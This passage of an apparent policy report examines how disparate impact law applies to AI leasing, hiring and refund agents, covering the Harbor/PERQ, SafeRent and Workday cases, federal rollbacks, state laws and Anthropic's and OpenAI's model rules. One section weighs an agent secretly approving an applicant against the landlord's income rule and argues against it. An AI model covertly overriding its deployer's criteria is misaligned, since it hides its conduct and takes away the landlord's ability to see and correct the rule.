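The leasing alternative would probably pass either side's test. Its missed-payment rate of 6.2% is well within the uncertainty around the old rate of 6.0%, as the monitor would require. In a direct comparison of the kind Upstart prefers, 8 of the 110 newcomers missed payments, only slightly more than the 6 or 7 that the old rate would predict.

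## Who answers for a rule the deployer wrote

A landlord and the vendor of its leasing agent have been sued together over a rule about housing vouchers. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a voucher, tried to rent a flat in Wheeling, a Chicago suburb. The AI leasing assistant on the property manager's website told her that her voucher would not be accepted. Open Communities (2024), a local fair-housing group, reports that it took up her complaint and investigated similar statements at more than 100 properties under the same management.

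Richardson and Open Communities sued under the Fair Housing Act in September 2023. The defendants included two Harbor Group companies, which managed the properties, and PERQ Software, which supplied the assistant. Open Communities alleged in *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) that the assistant detected voucher holders and told them of a blanket ban before they could apply. Black renters made up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% around Chicago. According to The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023), the complaint alleged that the defendants "intentionally employed" PERQ's system. That wording is compatible with a disparate impact claim because a company can deploy a system on purpose without meaning to exclude anyone because of race.

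The 78% figure describes voucher holders, whereas the first step of the test compares groups of prospective tenants. Open Communities also reported that Black people were overrepresented among voucher holders by a factor of two to ten in the regions where the assistant operated. Bayes' rule turns that into something closer to the comparison the test needs:

P(Black | voucher) ÷ P(Black) = P(voucher | Black) ÷ P(voucher)

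A Black resident was therefore two to ten times as likely as the average resident to hold a voucher. A court would still want figures for people looking for flats at Harbor's rents.

If the allegations are right, the assistant applied the ban exactly, and the rule caused the whole disparity. A matched-case test that swapped names would have found no difference in treatment. The application records might also have shown no disparity, because the assistant turned people away before they applied.

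The parties settled in January 2024 through a consent decree, which a court can enforce. Evanston Now reports that Harbor agreed not to refuse voucher holders solely because of their source of income, and to report voucher applications and denials in eight states to Open Communities for two years. PERQ promised not to supply any client with an assistant that breaks the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying housing to voucher applicants. The financial terms are confidential. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing and said they settled "solely to avoid the cost of additional litigation". No court decided whether PERQ was responsible for a ban that its customer had apparently chosen. But PERQ's promise covered all its clients, so it had a reason to read the rules they wrote.

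### When the landlord makes the final decision

SafeRent Solutions scores rental applicants and sends a report to the landlord, who formally accepts or refuses the applicant (ABC News, *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*). Mary Louis, Monica Douglas and a community organisation sued SafeRent and a property manager, Metropolitan Management Group, on behalf of low-income and minority voucher holders whom landlords had turned down. They argued that the score ignored vouchers, even though vouchers make tenants more likely to pay.

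The federal government supported the plaintiffs in a filing quoted by CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies. The government argued that the landlord does not see what SafeRent's algorithm considered, and the plaintiffs had alleged that SafeRent "effectively controls the decision to approve or reject a rental application".

In her July 2023 *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Angel Kelley refused to dismiss the Fair Housing Act claims against either company. According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein, she held that the Act covers SafeRent even though it is not a landlord, because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that property owners relied solely on its decisions.

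That ruling took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. Six days earlier, after a trial, a judge in Connecticut had rejected Fair Housing Act claims against the same company, under its former name (Bryant, 2023, *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*). The judge awarded Mikhail Arroyo, a severely disabled man, $4,000 under a separate law on consumer reports. A vendor that the Act covers can therefore still win at trial.

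SafeRent settled for $2.275 million, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. The *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts defines one of the two groups that could claim money as Black and Hispanic voucher holders who were refused housing in Massachusetts because of their SafeRent scores. For five years, SafeRent may not score voucher holders or recommend whether to accept them. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) quotes terms that require SafeRent's customers to certify that an applicant has no voucher before they can get that applicant's score. An outside party that the plaintiffs accept must validate any new score.

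The argument that worked against SafeRent fits only part of what our leasing agent does. The vendor has little control over refusals under the income test, because the landlord wrote the test and can see every factor it uses. The argument fits better when the model accepts one late applicant's excuse and rejects another's, because the landlord doesn't see why.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

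Title VII covers an employer's agents, in the legal sense of people or companies that act on its behalf. Derek Mobley's suit against Workday tests whether a software vendor can be such an agent. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and got none of them, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) by the Dayton radio station BIN 1340. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

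In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates, but she allowed the theory that it was the employers' agent to proceed. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a summary by the law firm Seyfarth, explains her reasoning. Employers had allegedly given Workday a job that recruiters used to do, rejecting applicants or moving them to the interview stage. She also worried that, without the agent theory, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if a vendor secretly built a tool that rejected graduates of historically Black colleges, since its customers would have had no intent to discriminate. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday itself meant to discriminate, however.

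The judge's theory depends on what the software contributes. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, provisionally let applicants over 40 sue Workday together. It excluded anyone whom the software had screened only on criteria that the employer alone had chosen. In that situation, the judge wrote, Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet that an employer used to sort people by age.

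By that reasoning, a vendor's position can differ from one clause of the deployer's policy to the next. The leasing agent resembles the spreadsheet when it multiplies the rent by three and compares the result with a pay slip, but it takes part in the decision when it judges whether double shifts are a "good reason". Lin was interpreting employment law, so a court hearing a housing case might not follow her, but her distinction closely matches the one between the effect of the rule and the effect of its execution.

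Lin's 2026 rulings mostly went against Workday. In March she held that job applicants, as well as existing employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot. In June she let claims under California law proceed, holding that a vendor is liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). But in January she had asked whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle a class action and described them as "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley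 v. Workday, Inc*.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software disadvantages anyone.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's arguments that two different companies built the three challenged features, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

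That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because almost everybody reports rejection or silence whatever the software does. Employers made about 27 million offers on 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, or one for every 13. A disparity would appear only in the rates, so it is more informative to test whether the gap between older and younger applicants is larger at the 112 employers than at the others, or whether it widened when an employer switched a feature on.

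### Who holds the evidence

Nobody in the Workday case can easily make that comparison, because the evidence is spread across several companies. The same problem arises with a leasing agent.

| Company | What it holds | What it can do alone | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The rule, its reasons, the applicants' files and later payments | Run the rule as code, justify it and try other versions of it | The vendor's prompts and old versions of the agent |
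| Vendor | Prompts, tool settings and logs | Rerun the agent, run matched cases and try other prompts | The reasons for the rule, and how accepted tenants turned out |
| Developer | The model and its internal activity | Run matched cases on invented files and change the model | The rule, the prompts and the real applicants |

The deployer can take the written rule through all three steps of the legal test by itself, provided it knows or can estimate which group each applicant belongs to. It can also measure the total gap in the agent's decisions, but it needs the vendor to find out why the agent added 7 points to that gap, because the replay method requires rerunning the agent as it was at the time. The vendor can detect whether the agent reacts to names without any customer's help, but it can't justify an income threshold it did not choose. The developer can do the least with the legal test,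 but only it can retrain the model, unless the model's weights are open.

The companies might not share the data they hold. Lin expected in 2025 that Workday could probably retrieve its customers' applicant data, since its contracts make an exception for court orders, but in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler found that the exception did not give Workday control of the data. Under the contract, quoted by CDF Labor Law (2026), the customer owns "all right, title and interest" in its content. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the third parties the plaintiffs subpoenaed had meanwhile told them to ask Workday.

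Beeler also let Workday withhold its bias tests under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. She did order Workday to produce its federal workforce reports, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend running bias tests under a lawyer's direction so that privilege will cover them. The advice makes sense for a single company, but it keeps some of the best evidence of how the tools carry out a rule from applicants and customers. It also makes the tests harder for the vendor to use, since a company that wanted to defend itself with the results would probably have to disclose them.

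Even a full exchange of records could fail to show which groups people belong to. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the plaintiffs asked for group membership in the data Workday had used to check its models for bias, and the company answered that "no such data exists". Lin has suggested using graduation year as a stand-in for age.

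A landlord can avoid much of this by signing a contract that gives it the right to export every conversation with the prompt and model version attached, rerun old versions for a fixed period, and see the results of any bias test the vendor relies on in its sales material.

### What the agent can tell from one case

When the leasing agent answers an applicant, it has only that applicant's file, so it cannot compute a selection rate. The landlord could give an agent the whole log and ask for an audit as a separate task.

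The agent usually has the rule without the reasons for it. The landlord's system prompt requires an income of three times the full rent but includes no records of whether voucher tenants miss payments. Without those records, the agent can't carry out the second step of the disparate impact test or judge whether an alternative would protect the rent equally well.

The agent has good reason to question the rule. Its model has probably learned from its training text that Black Americans are overrepresented among voucher holders, and the agent can calculate from the file that the rule requires an income of $4,500 a month from someone who would owe $400. But this doesn't establish a disparate impact, because the local applicants may not resemble the national pattern and the landlord may have evidence the agent has never seen.

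A rule can be simpler to assess when the law bans it outright. Since 2023, Illinois has barred landlords from refusing tenants because of a lawful source of income. An agent told to turn away all voucher holders in Wheeling, Illinois, can see the problem without statistics if it knows the property's location and the current law.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, asks Claude to treat a deployer's instructions much as an employee would treat those of a relatively trusted employer. Claude should follow even an odd instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, stated or not, but should give the deployer less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm rises. Whatever the deployer writes, Claude should not facilitate clearly illegal actions against users, such as illegal discrimination based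 on protected characteristics, and should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes a ban on illegal activity that outranks a deployer's instructions. In one example, a landlord wants help reviewing tenant applications but won't consider anyone from a particular minority group. The model is supposed to decline to apply that exclusion and offer to help with lawful criteria.

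The two companies therefore give much the same answer on disparate treatment, but neither sets out what a model should do about a neutral rule whose harm shows only in aggregate results. The income test is illegal only if it fails the three-step test. Anthropic's word "clearly" seems to leave such a rule in force. OpenAI's wording could cover it in principle, but the model would have no way of knowing whether the rule is illegal. Under either document, the leasing agent will normally apply the income test.

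Anthropic's protections for users apply less directly to an applicant whose file an agent scores in the background because, unlike an applicant who chats with the leasing agent, she is not a user. Anthropic's general guidance on avoiding harm to third parties still applies to her.

Anthropic's standard for business reasons is much looser than the law's. Claude checks whether a good reason for a rule could exist, while a court asks a landlord to show one. The looser standard is sensible for an agent that can't demand payment records, but it means a landlord gains nothing in court by pointing out that the model followed the rule.

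### Comply, interpret, flag or refuse

Suppose an applicant has an income of $1,300 a month and a voucher that would leave her owing $400. Her documents arrive a day late because she has been working double shifts.

The agent could apply the income test and turn her down. That leaves the landlord's 20-point gap in place, but it leaves an accurate record of what the landlord's rule does. Much depends on whether the agent gives her the real reason. Harbor's assistant told Richardson plainly about the vouchers, so she could complain and Open Communities could look for the same statement elsewhere. A vague message about not meeting the criteria would have hidden the rule.

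Where the policy leaves room for interpretation, the agent can ask every late applicant for a reason and accept double shifts as a reason from anyone. It has to read the policy the same way for everybody, because reading it generously only for applicants who seem to belong to group B would be disparate treatment. Interpretation also won't make this applicant eligible. Even if the agent counted her $1,100 subsidy as income, she would have $2,400 against a requirement of $4,500, and the policy explicitly bases that requirement on the full rent.

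The third option is for the agent to apply the rule and flag it to the landlord. In the flag, the agent should name the clause, explain that it compares voucher holders' income with rent they won't owe, and suggest using the tenant's share instead. Flagging takes little effort and puts the question to the party with the payment records. But an agent with no memory between chats could send up to 190 identical notes, one for each voucher holder in the example, and staff would soon ignore them. The vendor should therefore group the flags by clause and show the landlord a count. Some deployers may prefer not to receive flags, given Prince and Schwarcz's view of businesses that knowingly keep a hidden proxy, but ignorance would not protect the landlord from a disparate impact claim.

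An agent is right to refuse a rule that excludes people by a protected trait or that local law plainly forbids. Refusing works badly for the income test, because nearly every rule produces some disparity. Even the landlord's policy with no income test would approve 92% of group A and 88% of group B. An agent that refused to apply any rule with a disparity would be useless to the landlord, and the applicant might gain nothing if staff then applied the same test by hand.

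The agent should accept this applicant's excuse, refuse her on income and tell her that is the reason, and flag the clause. If the landlord allows hand-offs, the agent should send her file to the leasing manager before closing it.

### Whether an agent should quietly correct the rule

An agent could also approve her by comparing her income with her own share of the rent, without telling the landlord. In the invented payment records, this would raise missed payments only from 6.0% to 6.2%, but the agent doesn't have those records. At a building where tenants often lost their vouchers, the same correction could be expensive, and the landlord would not know why its losses had grown.

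A secret correction would also hide the evidence of the income test's effect. Approvals would look balanced while the test stayed in the instructions, so the landlord would have no reason to fix it. The next model update might end the correction without anyone noticing, and staff who handled files by hand would keep refusing people the agent accepted. The vendor's legal position could also change, because an agent that departs from the landlord's criteria no longer carries them out by rote, which is what kept Lin's spreadsheet from being a legal agent. Because one model may serve thousands of deployers, a mistaken correction could spread much further than one clerk's.

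The reply is that open objection can be slow and easy to ignore. Mobley sued in February 2023, and in March 2027 the court will still be deciding whether applicants can sue as a group. A landlord that wants voucher holders gone will delete the agent's flags. People often admire a clerk who bends a harsh rule. The agent is also not neutral, since its own readings and omissions already add 7 points to the gap.

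These are good reasons for agents to object and to use honestly whatever discretion the policy gives them, but they are weaker reasons for secrecy. An agent can openly refuse to apply a plainly illegal rule, and if the rule's legality is unclear, it can hand the case to the manager, who can make an exception. Secretly correcting the outcome changes the result mainly when the landlord would hear the objection and still say no, and then the agent would be overruling the landlord's decision on the basis of one file. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly be open about what it won't do instead of secretly doing less than it appears to.

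Applicants bear the harm, because someone refused in March does not get the flat if the landlord changes its rule in June. The landlord can reduce that harm by having the agent keep flagged files open until a manager has looked at them.

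## Where the test has legal force, and the case against it

The Fair Housing Act covers the leasing agent because the agent decides who can rent a home. A retailer's refund agent could run on the same model and reject the same excuses from group B just as often, but in most of the United States the customers it refused would have no disparate impact claim. American civil rights statutes cover particular kinds of transaction, so an auditor must first identify which kind the agent handles.

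### Which decisions the test covers

| The agent's decision | Main federal law | Can the person affected bring a disparate impact claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and promotion | Title VII | Yes, because Congress wrote the test into the statute |
| Renting or selling a home | Fair Housing Act | Yes, under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision |
| Mortgages | Fair Housing Act and Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
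| Car loans, credit cards, personal loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed, and the federal regulator says no |
| Insurance | Fair Housing Act for homes, otherwise mainly state law | Disputed for homes, generally no for the rest |
| Services that receive federal money | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | No |
| Refunds, discounts, service priority | Section 1981 and Title II of the Civil Rights Act | No, apart from some disability claims |

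Two federal laws come close to covering refunds. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens, and a purchase is a contract. But a plaintiff has to prove intentional discrimination, as the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes. Title II bans discrimination in public accommodations, but it mainly lists hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and places of entertainment, so it doesn't cover most shops. The Ninth Circuit also held in *Hardie v. NCAA* (2017) that Title II doesn't support disparate impact claims.

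The law is different for disability, because the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to shops and bars eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the business needs those criteria. A refund agent that required a phone call could break that rule even if nobody intended to exclude deaf customers.

Which law applies depends on what the agent decides, even if the business calls the work customer service. When the landlord's agent decides whether to return a deposit, it is applying the terms of a tenancy, which the Fair Housing Act covers. When a shop's agent gives a customer three extra months to pay, the shop may be granting credit.

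Among the states, New Jersey's law covers refunds most clearly. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025 for employment, housing, credit, contracting and public accommodations, which in New Jersey include ordinary shops. Suppose a shop's agent refunds money only to the card the customer paid with, and customers in group B pay in cash more often. A New Jersey customer could make the shop justify that rule. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act also covers shops and treats practices with a discriminatory effect as violations. California's Unruh Act covers nearly every business, but the state's supreme court has held that a plaintiff must generally prove intent to discriminate.

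The states are the main regulators of insurance. Home insurers have fought the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) for more than a decade over whether the Fair Housing Act's test applies to them. A 2021 Colorado law sets something close to a disparate impact test for other kinds of insurance. Under that law, an insurer discriminates unfairly if its outside data or algorithm correlates with a trait such as race and produces disproportionately bad results for a group defined by that trait, beyond what the insurer's losses and costs can reasonably explain.

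### The federal retreat

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in HUD's January 2026 proposal. A president can't repeal a statute, so the order directed agencies to review their own regulations.

| Date | Change | Position in early December 2026 |
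|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | The Justice Department removes disparate impact from its Title VI regulations | Final |
| January 14, 2026 | HUD proposes to delete its disparate impact rule | Apparently still a proposal |
| During 2026 | The transportation, education and health departments drop disparate impact under Title VI | Rescinded |
| July 21, 2026 | New credit rules take effect | In force, with a lawsuit pending |
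| October 2026 | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sends its withdrawal of the 1978 selection guidelines to the White House | Apparently not yet published |
| October 28, 2026 | The EEOC withdraws its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records | Effective immediately |

The Title VI changes are the most complete. Title VI bars anyone who receives federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that Congress added disparate impact to Title VII but never to Title VI. Under Title VI, the ban on unjustified disparate impact came from regulations that each department wrote, and the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private parties can't sue to enforce them. Once a department deletes its regulation, nobody can bring a disparate impact claim under it.

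The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate impact regulation in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July, the Education Department changed its rule so that a school policy that harms one group more than others counts as discrimination only if the harm is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The health department has also eliminated the test in a final rule, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). A hospital or clinic whose booking agent gives one racial group later appointments no longer has to justify that effect to the department under Title VI, unless there is evidence of intent.

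In housing, HUD's proposal to leave the test to the courts is a smaller change than it looks. HUD argues that its rule no longer carries much weight because, since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. It says the proposal would not "affect any rights or obligations". Tenants could still rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, but they would lose a written statement of what each side must prove, so the outcome would depend more on which court heard the case. HUD has issued three versions of that statement since 2013, and a court blocked the 2020 version before it took effect.

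In employment, the EEOC has pulled back from enforcing the test but has done less to change the law. In September 2025 it told its staff to close pending disparate impact complaints, leaving workers to sue on their own. Withdrawing its 1978 guidelines won't stop them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that the worker's claim and the employer's defence are both in Title VII itself, which private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use. The agenda listed final action on the withdrawal for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but such dates are only estimates.

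Employers also lose guidance on how to validate a test when the guidelines are withdrawn. Courts had long accepted the guidelines' method as a way to prove business necessity. Judges may keep using its principles, so an employer that throws away its validation records could lose its best defence.

The withdrawn guidance on criminal records concerned rules like the one under which Douglas El lost his job as a driver in Philadelphia. The EEOC noted that employers don't have to abandon lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance.

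### Credit after July 2026

Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for an "effects test", the lending industry's name for disparate impact. A lender still breaks the rule if it picks or applies a neutral feature as a proxy, intending to disadvantage a group, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under this version, the college default rates in the Earnest case would support a federal credit claim only if someone had used them with that intent. But Massachusetts brought that case, and state laws can still cover disparate impact.

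The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which matters for agents that hold conversations. The old ban extended to a lender's acts and practices. The new one covers only words and images that the lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. A lending agent that told a retired customer not to bother applying would still break it. An agent that reminded some people but not others to finish their applications probably wouldn't, unless it chose them by a protected trait. An auditor reading an agent's logs can find many early departures that the ban no longer covers.

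On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a coalition of fair-housing groups, and three other organisations sued to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The final brief is due on January 12, 2027, and an appeal is likely whoever wins.

The case against the test rests mainly on the credit statute's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court looked for language about the consequences of an action as well as the mindset behind it, and found it in the Fair Housing Act, which forbids landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a trait and has no similar phrase. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the statute on *Griggs*, that a Senate report said so, and that regulators under both parties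 read it to cover disparate impact for 50 years.

This history is good evidence of what Congress expected, but the current Supreme Court usually gives the text more weight. Consumer Finance Monitor says the conservative majority may well side with the regulator. Until a higher court decides, a borrower can ask a judge to reject the regulator's reading, and a mortgage applicant can rely on the Fair Housing Act instead.

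### What the states are doing

On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will enforce them. According to NFHA (2026), the guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care, a list that doesn't include ordinary shopping.

Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting workers to discrimination in decisions such as hiring and promotion, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Employers also can't use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The AI provision doesn't spell out a business necessity defence, so courts will have to decide how far an employer can justify a disparity.

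California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias relevant to a claim or a defence, including how recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. Maryland added protection against policies with a discriminatory effect to its fair housing law in May 2026, according to NCLC. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law still covers disparate impact.

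Colorado passed the most ambitious law, the 2024 AI Act. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact, in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and insurance. Lawmakers postponed it to June 2026 and then moved to a narrower law, due to start in January 2027. The new version appears to replace the duty of care with notices, explanations of bad outcomes and human review. Colorado's older civil rights laws still apply.

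Federal pressure was part of the background. A December 2025 executive order on state AI laws objected that Colorado's Act might force models to give false answers to avoid a disparate impact, and directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. New Jersey's rules would be harder to attack on that ground because they apply to clerks as well as software.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, by contrast, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it specifies that a disparate impact alone isn't enough to show that intent. The Act, in force since January 2026, doesn't displace federal law, so the leasing agent could still lead to a Fair Housing Act claim in Dallas.

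A national retailer's refund agent could therefore apply one policy that is safe in Texas but open to challenge in New Jersey. National Law Review advises employers in several states to treat the strictest state's law as the practical minimum. The same approach makes sense for retailers, since running a separate agent in each state would cost more than fixing a rule that serves no purpose.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

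European law covers ordinary customer service much more fully. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 applies to goods and services as well as jobs and housing. Under it, a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Separate directives cover sex in goods and services, and religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. The UK's Equality Act 2010 also covers services, and requires a practice that disadvantages a protected group to be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In both systems, the business must address less harmful alternatives when it justifies the practice, so the customer doesn't have to prove that one exists. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants needn't explain why a practice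 disadvantages their group. Older and ethnic minority candidates had failed a civil service promotion test more often, for reasons nobody had identified. An AI agent could easily produce the same kind of unexplained disparity.

### The constitutional objection

The most developed official case against the test is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026, written for the EEOC. The Office starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure others to do so. It argues that nearly every hiring requirement produces a disparity for some group, so an employer that could be sued over any disparity has a reason to watch the racial results of its decisions and change its decisions accordingly, which means making them because of race. The Office concludes that a law imposing liability for effects alone makes the government responsible for that discrimination.

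Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam. White candidates did better, and no Black candidate scored high enough for the open posts. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had expected promotion sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. It held that an employer can't take such a step because of race without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would one day have to decide whether the test is constitutional.

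The Office would use the test only to detect practices that probably reflect hidden intent, and it doesn't ask courts to strike the test down. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court similarly limited a section of the Voting Rights Act. The Office also adds three limits to Title VII.

The first limit makes business necessity easy to prove. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and courts would presume that common selection methods are related to the job. The Office's list of those methods includes high school graduation requirements, so courts would now presume that Duke Power's diploma rule was related to the job. The Office accounts for *Griggs* by pointing to the company's history of segregation as a sign of likely discriminatory intent, although the lower courts had found no such intent.

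The second limit requires the worker, from the first complaint onward, to name the specific practice and give facts showing that it caused the disparity. This is hard for someone an agent has rejected, because the replay method requires the employer's logs, and plaintiffs usually get those only after the complaint has survived an early challenge.

Under the third limit, the worker must prove that an alternative has less impact and works equally well, including on cost. The worker loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Upstart's Model 2 would fail because the lender and the monitor debated it. If courts applied the same limit to housing, the landlord could keep its income test by pointing to the rise in missed payments from 6.0% to 6.2%.

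The opinion doesn't bind courts, though the EEOC is likely to follow it. The Justice Department announced that businesses can use aptitude tests and background checks "without fear of violating Title VII" just because groups get different results. That assurance is too optimistic because private plaintiffs can still sue. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination, so it doesn't cover the age claims against Workday.

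The Office also rejects the view that only minorities and women can bring these claims. It cites *Griggs* and *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court refused to set a higher standard for majority-group plaintiffs in disparate treatment cases. An auditor should therefore test for disparities against every group, including white men, whose names scored lowest in AgentFairBench's significant results.

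### The replies

The first limit is hard to reconcile with Title VII's wording. Congress requires the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job related, while a presumption of job-relatedness shifts much of that burden back to the employee. Even the employer-friendly *Wards Cove* decision required a practice to serve the employer's goals "in a significant way". A merely convenient practice might fail that standard but pass the Office's. The Office answers that Congress reversed only the *Wards Cove* holding on who bears the burden, and that courts should prefer a reading that avoids constitutional trouble. The second answer depends on the argument from *Ricci*.

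In *Ricci*, a city saw its test results and then cancelled them because of the race of those who had passed. The majority added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Changing a rule for everyone is different from deciding a person's case by race, as the leasing agent example shows.

| What the landlord does | Does anyone's group affect their own case? | Closest to *Ricci*? |
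|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to accept excuses from group B more readily | Yes | It is ordinary disparate treatment |
| Cancels approvals it has already given because too many went to group A | Yes | Yes |
| Compares every future applicant's income with their own share of the rent | No | No |
| Tries many thresholds and adopts one only because it equalises the groups | No | Disputed |

In the third row, the agent doesn't need data on anyone's group, and voucher holders from groups A and B benefit in the same way. The landlord also has a reason unrelated to race, because the new rule measures the debt the tenant will actually owe.

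The Office answers that a neutral change still discriminates if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because it disadvantages the group whose share falls. It cites *Callais*, which concerned government decisions, and a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito from the Court's refusal in 2024 to hear a school admissions case. The majority in *Inclusive Communities*, by contrast, wrote that "mere awareness of race" doesn't doom an attempt to solve a problem by race-neutral means. But three of the five justices in that majority have since left the Court, so a deployer shouldn't treat the point as settled.

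How strongly the test pushes firms towards quotas is a factual question, but the Office relies on court cases and reasoning about incentives, not data on how employers behave. The worry has some basis, since in some courts a deployer whose agent makes many decisions may have to justify even a tiny disparity. But a business with records that support its rule can win without changing anything, as the Arizona water district did, while a quota would expose an employer to a disparate treatment claim. An employer that understands the law therefore has good reason to test its rule before it considers its racial totals.

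The Office's version of the test also fits AI agents badly because it treats a disparity as evidence of what someone intended. If a model's training makes it less likely to accept excuses written in one dialect, nobody at the landlord or the vendor may have intended that, and there is no hidden motive to detect. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues for the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the useful question about any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. It is reasonable to presume that a typing test is related to a typist's job, but that presumption is much weaker for an agent when nobody knows the reasons for its decisions.

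An applicant could still win under the Office's reading if the business learned of an alternative that was just as good and no more expensive, and refused it, because the refusal would suggest a discriminatory motive. A careful audit could therefore supply evidence of intent that the agent's own decisions do not provide.

### The Montgomery County case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a case about four selective middle schools in Maryland. Its decision could affect how safely a business or public body can change a neutral rule to reduce a disparity.

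About ten years ago the school district began considering poverty at applicants' schools. Asian American students were concentrated in more affluent schools, and their share of places fell. At one school it fell from 45.6% to 31.5% during a trial of the new criteria, according to the parents' complaint as reported by K-12 Dive, an education news site. The parents sued in 2020. The district later adopted a lottery for students who score well on standardised tests, with a higher qualifying score for those at affluent schools.

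The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students still won a larger share of places than their share of applicants. The parents reply that this would let a government set a racial target, hit it and escape any inquiry into its motives, as long as it didn't mention race. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) describes the question as whether a group that says a neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The district calls its plan a "colorblind lottery".

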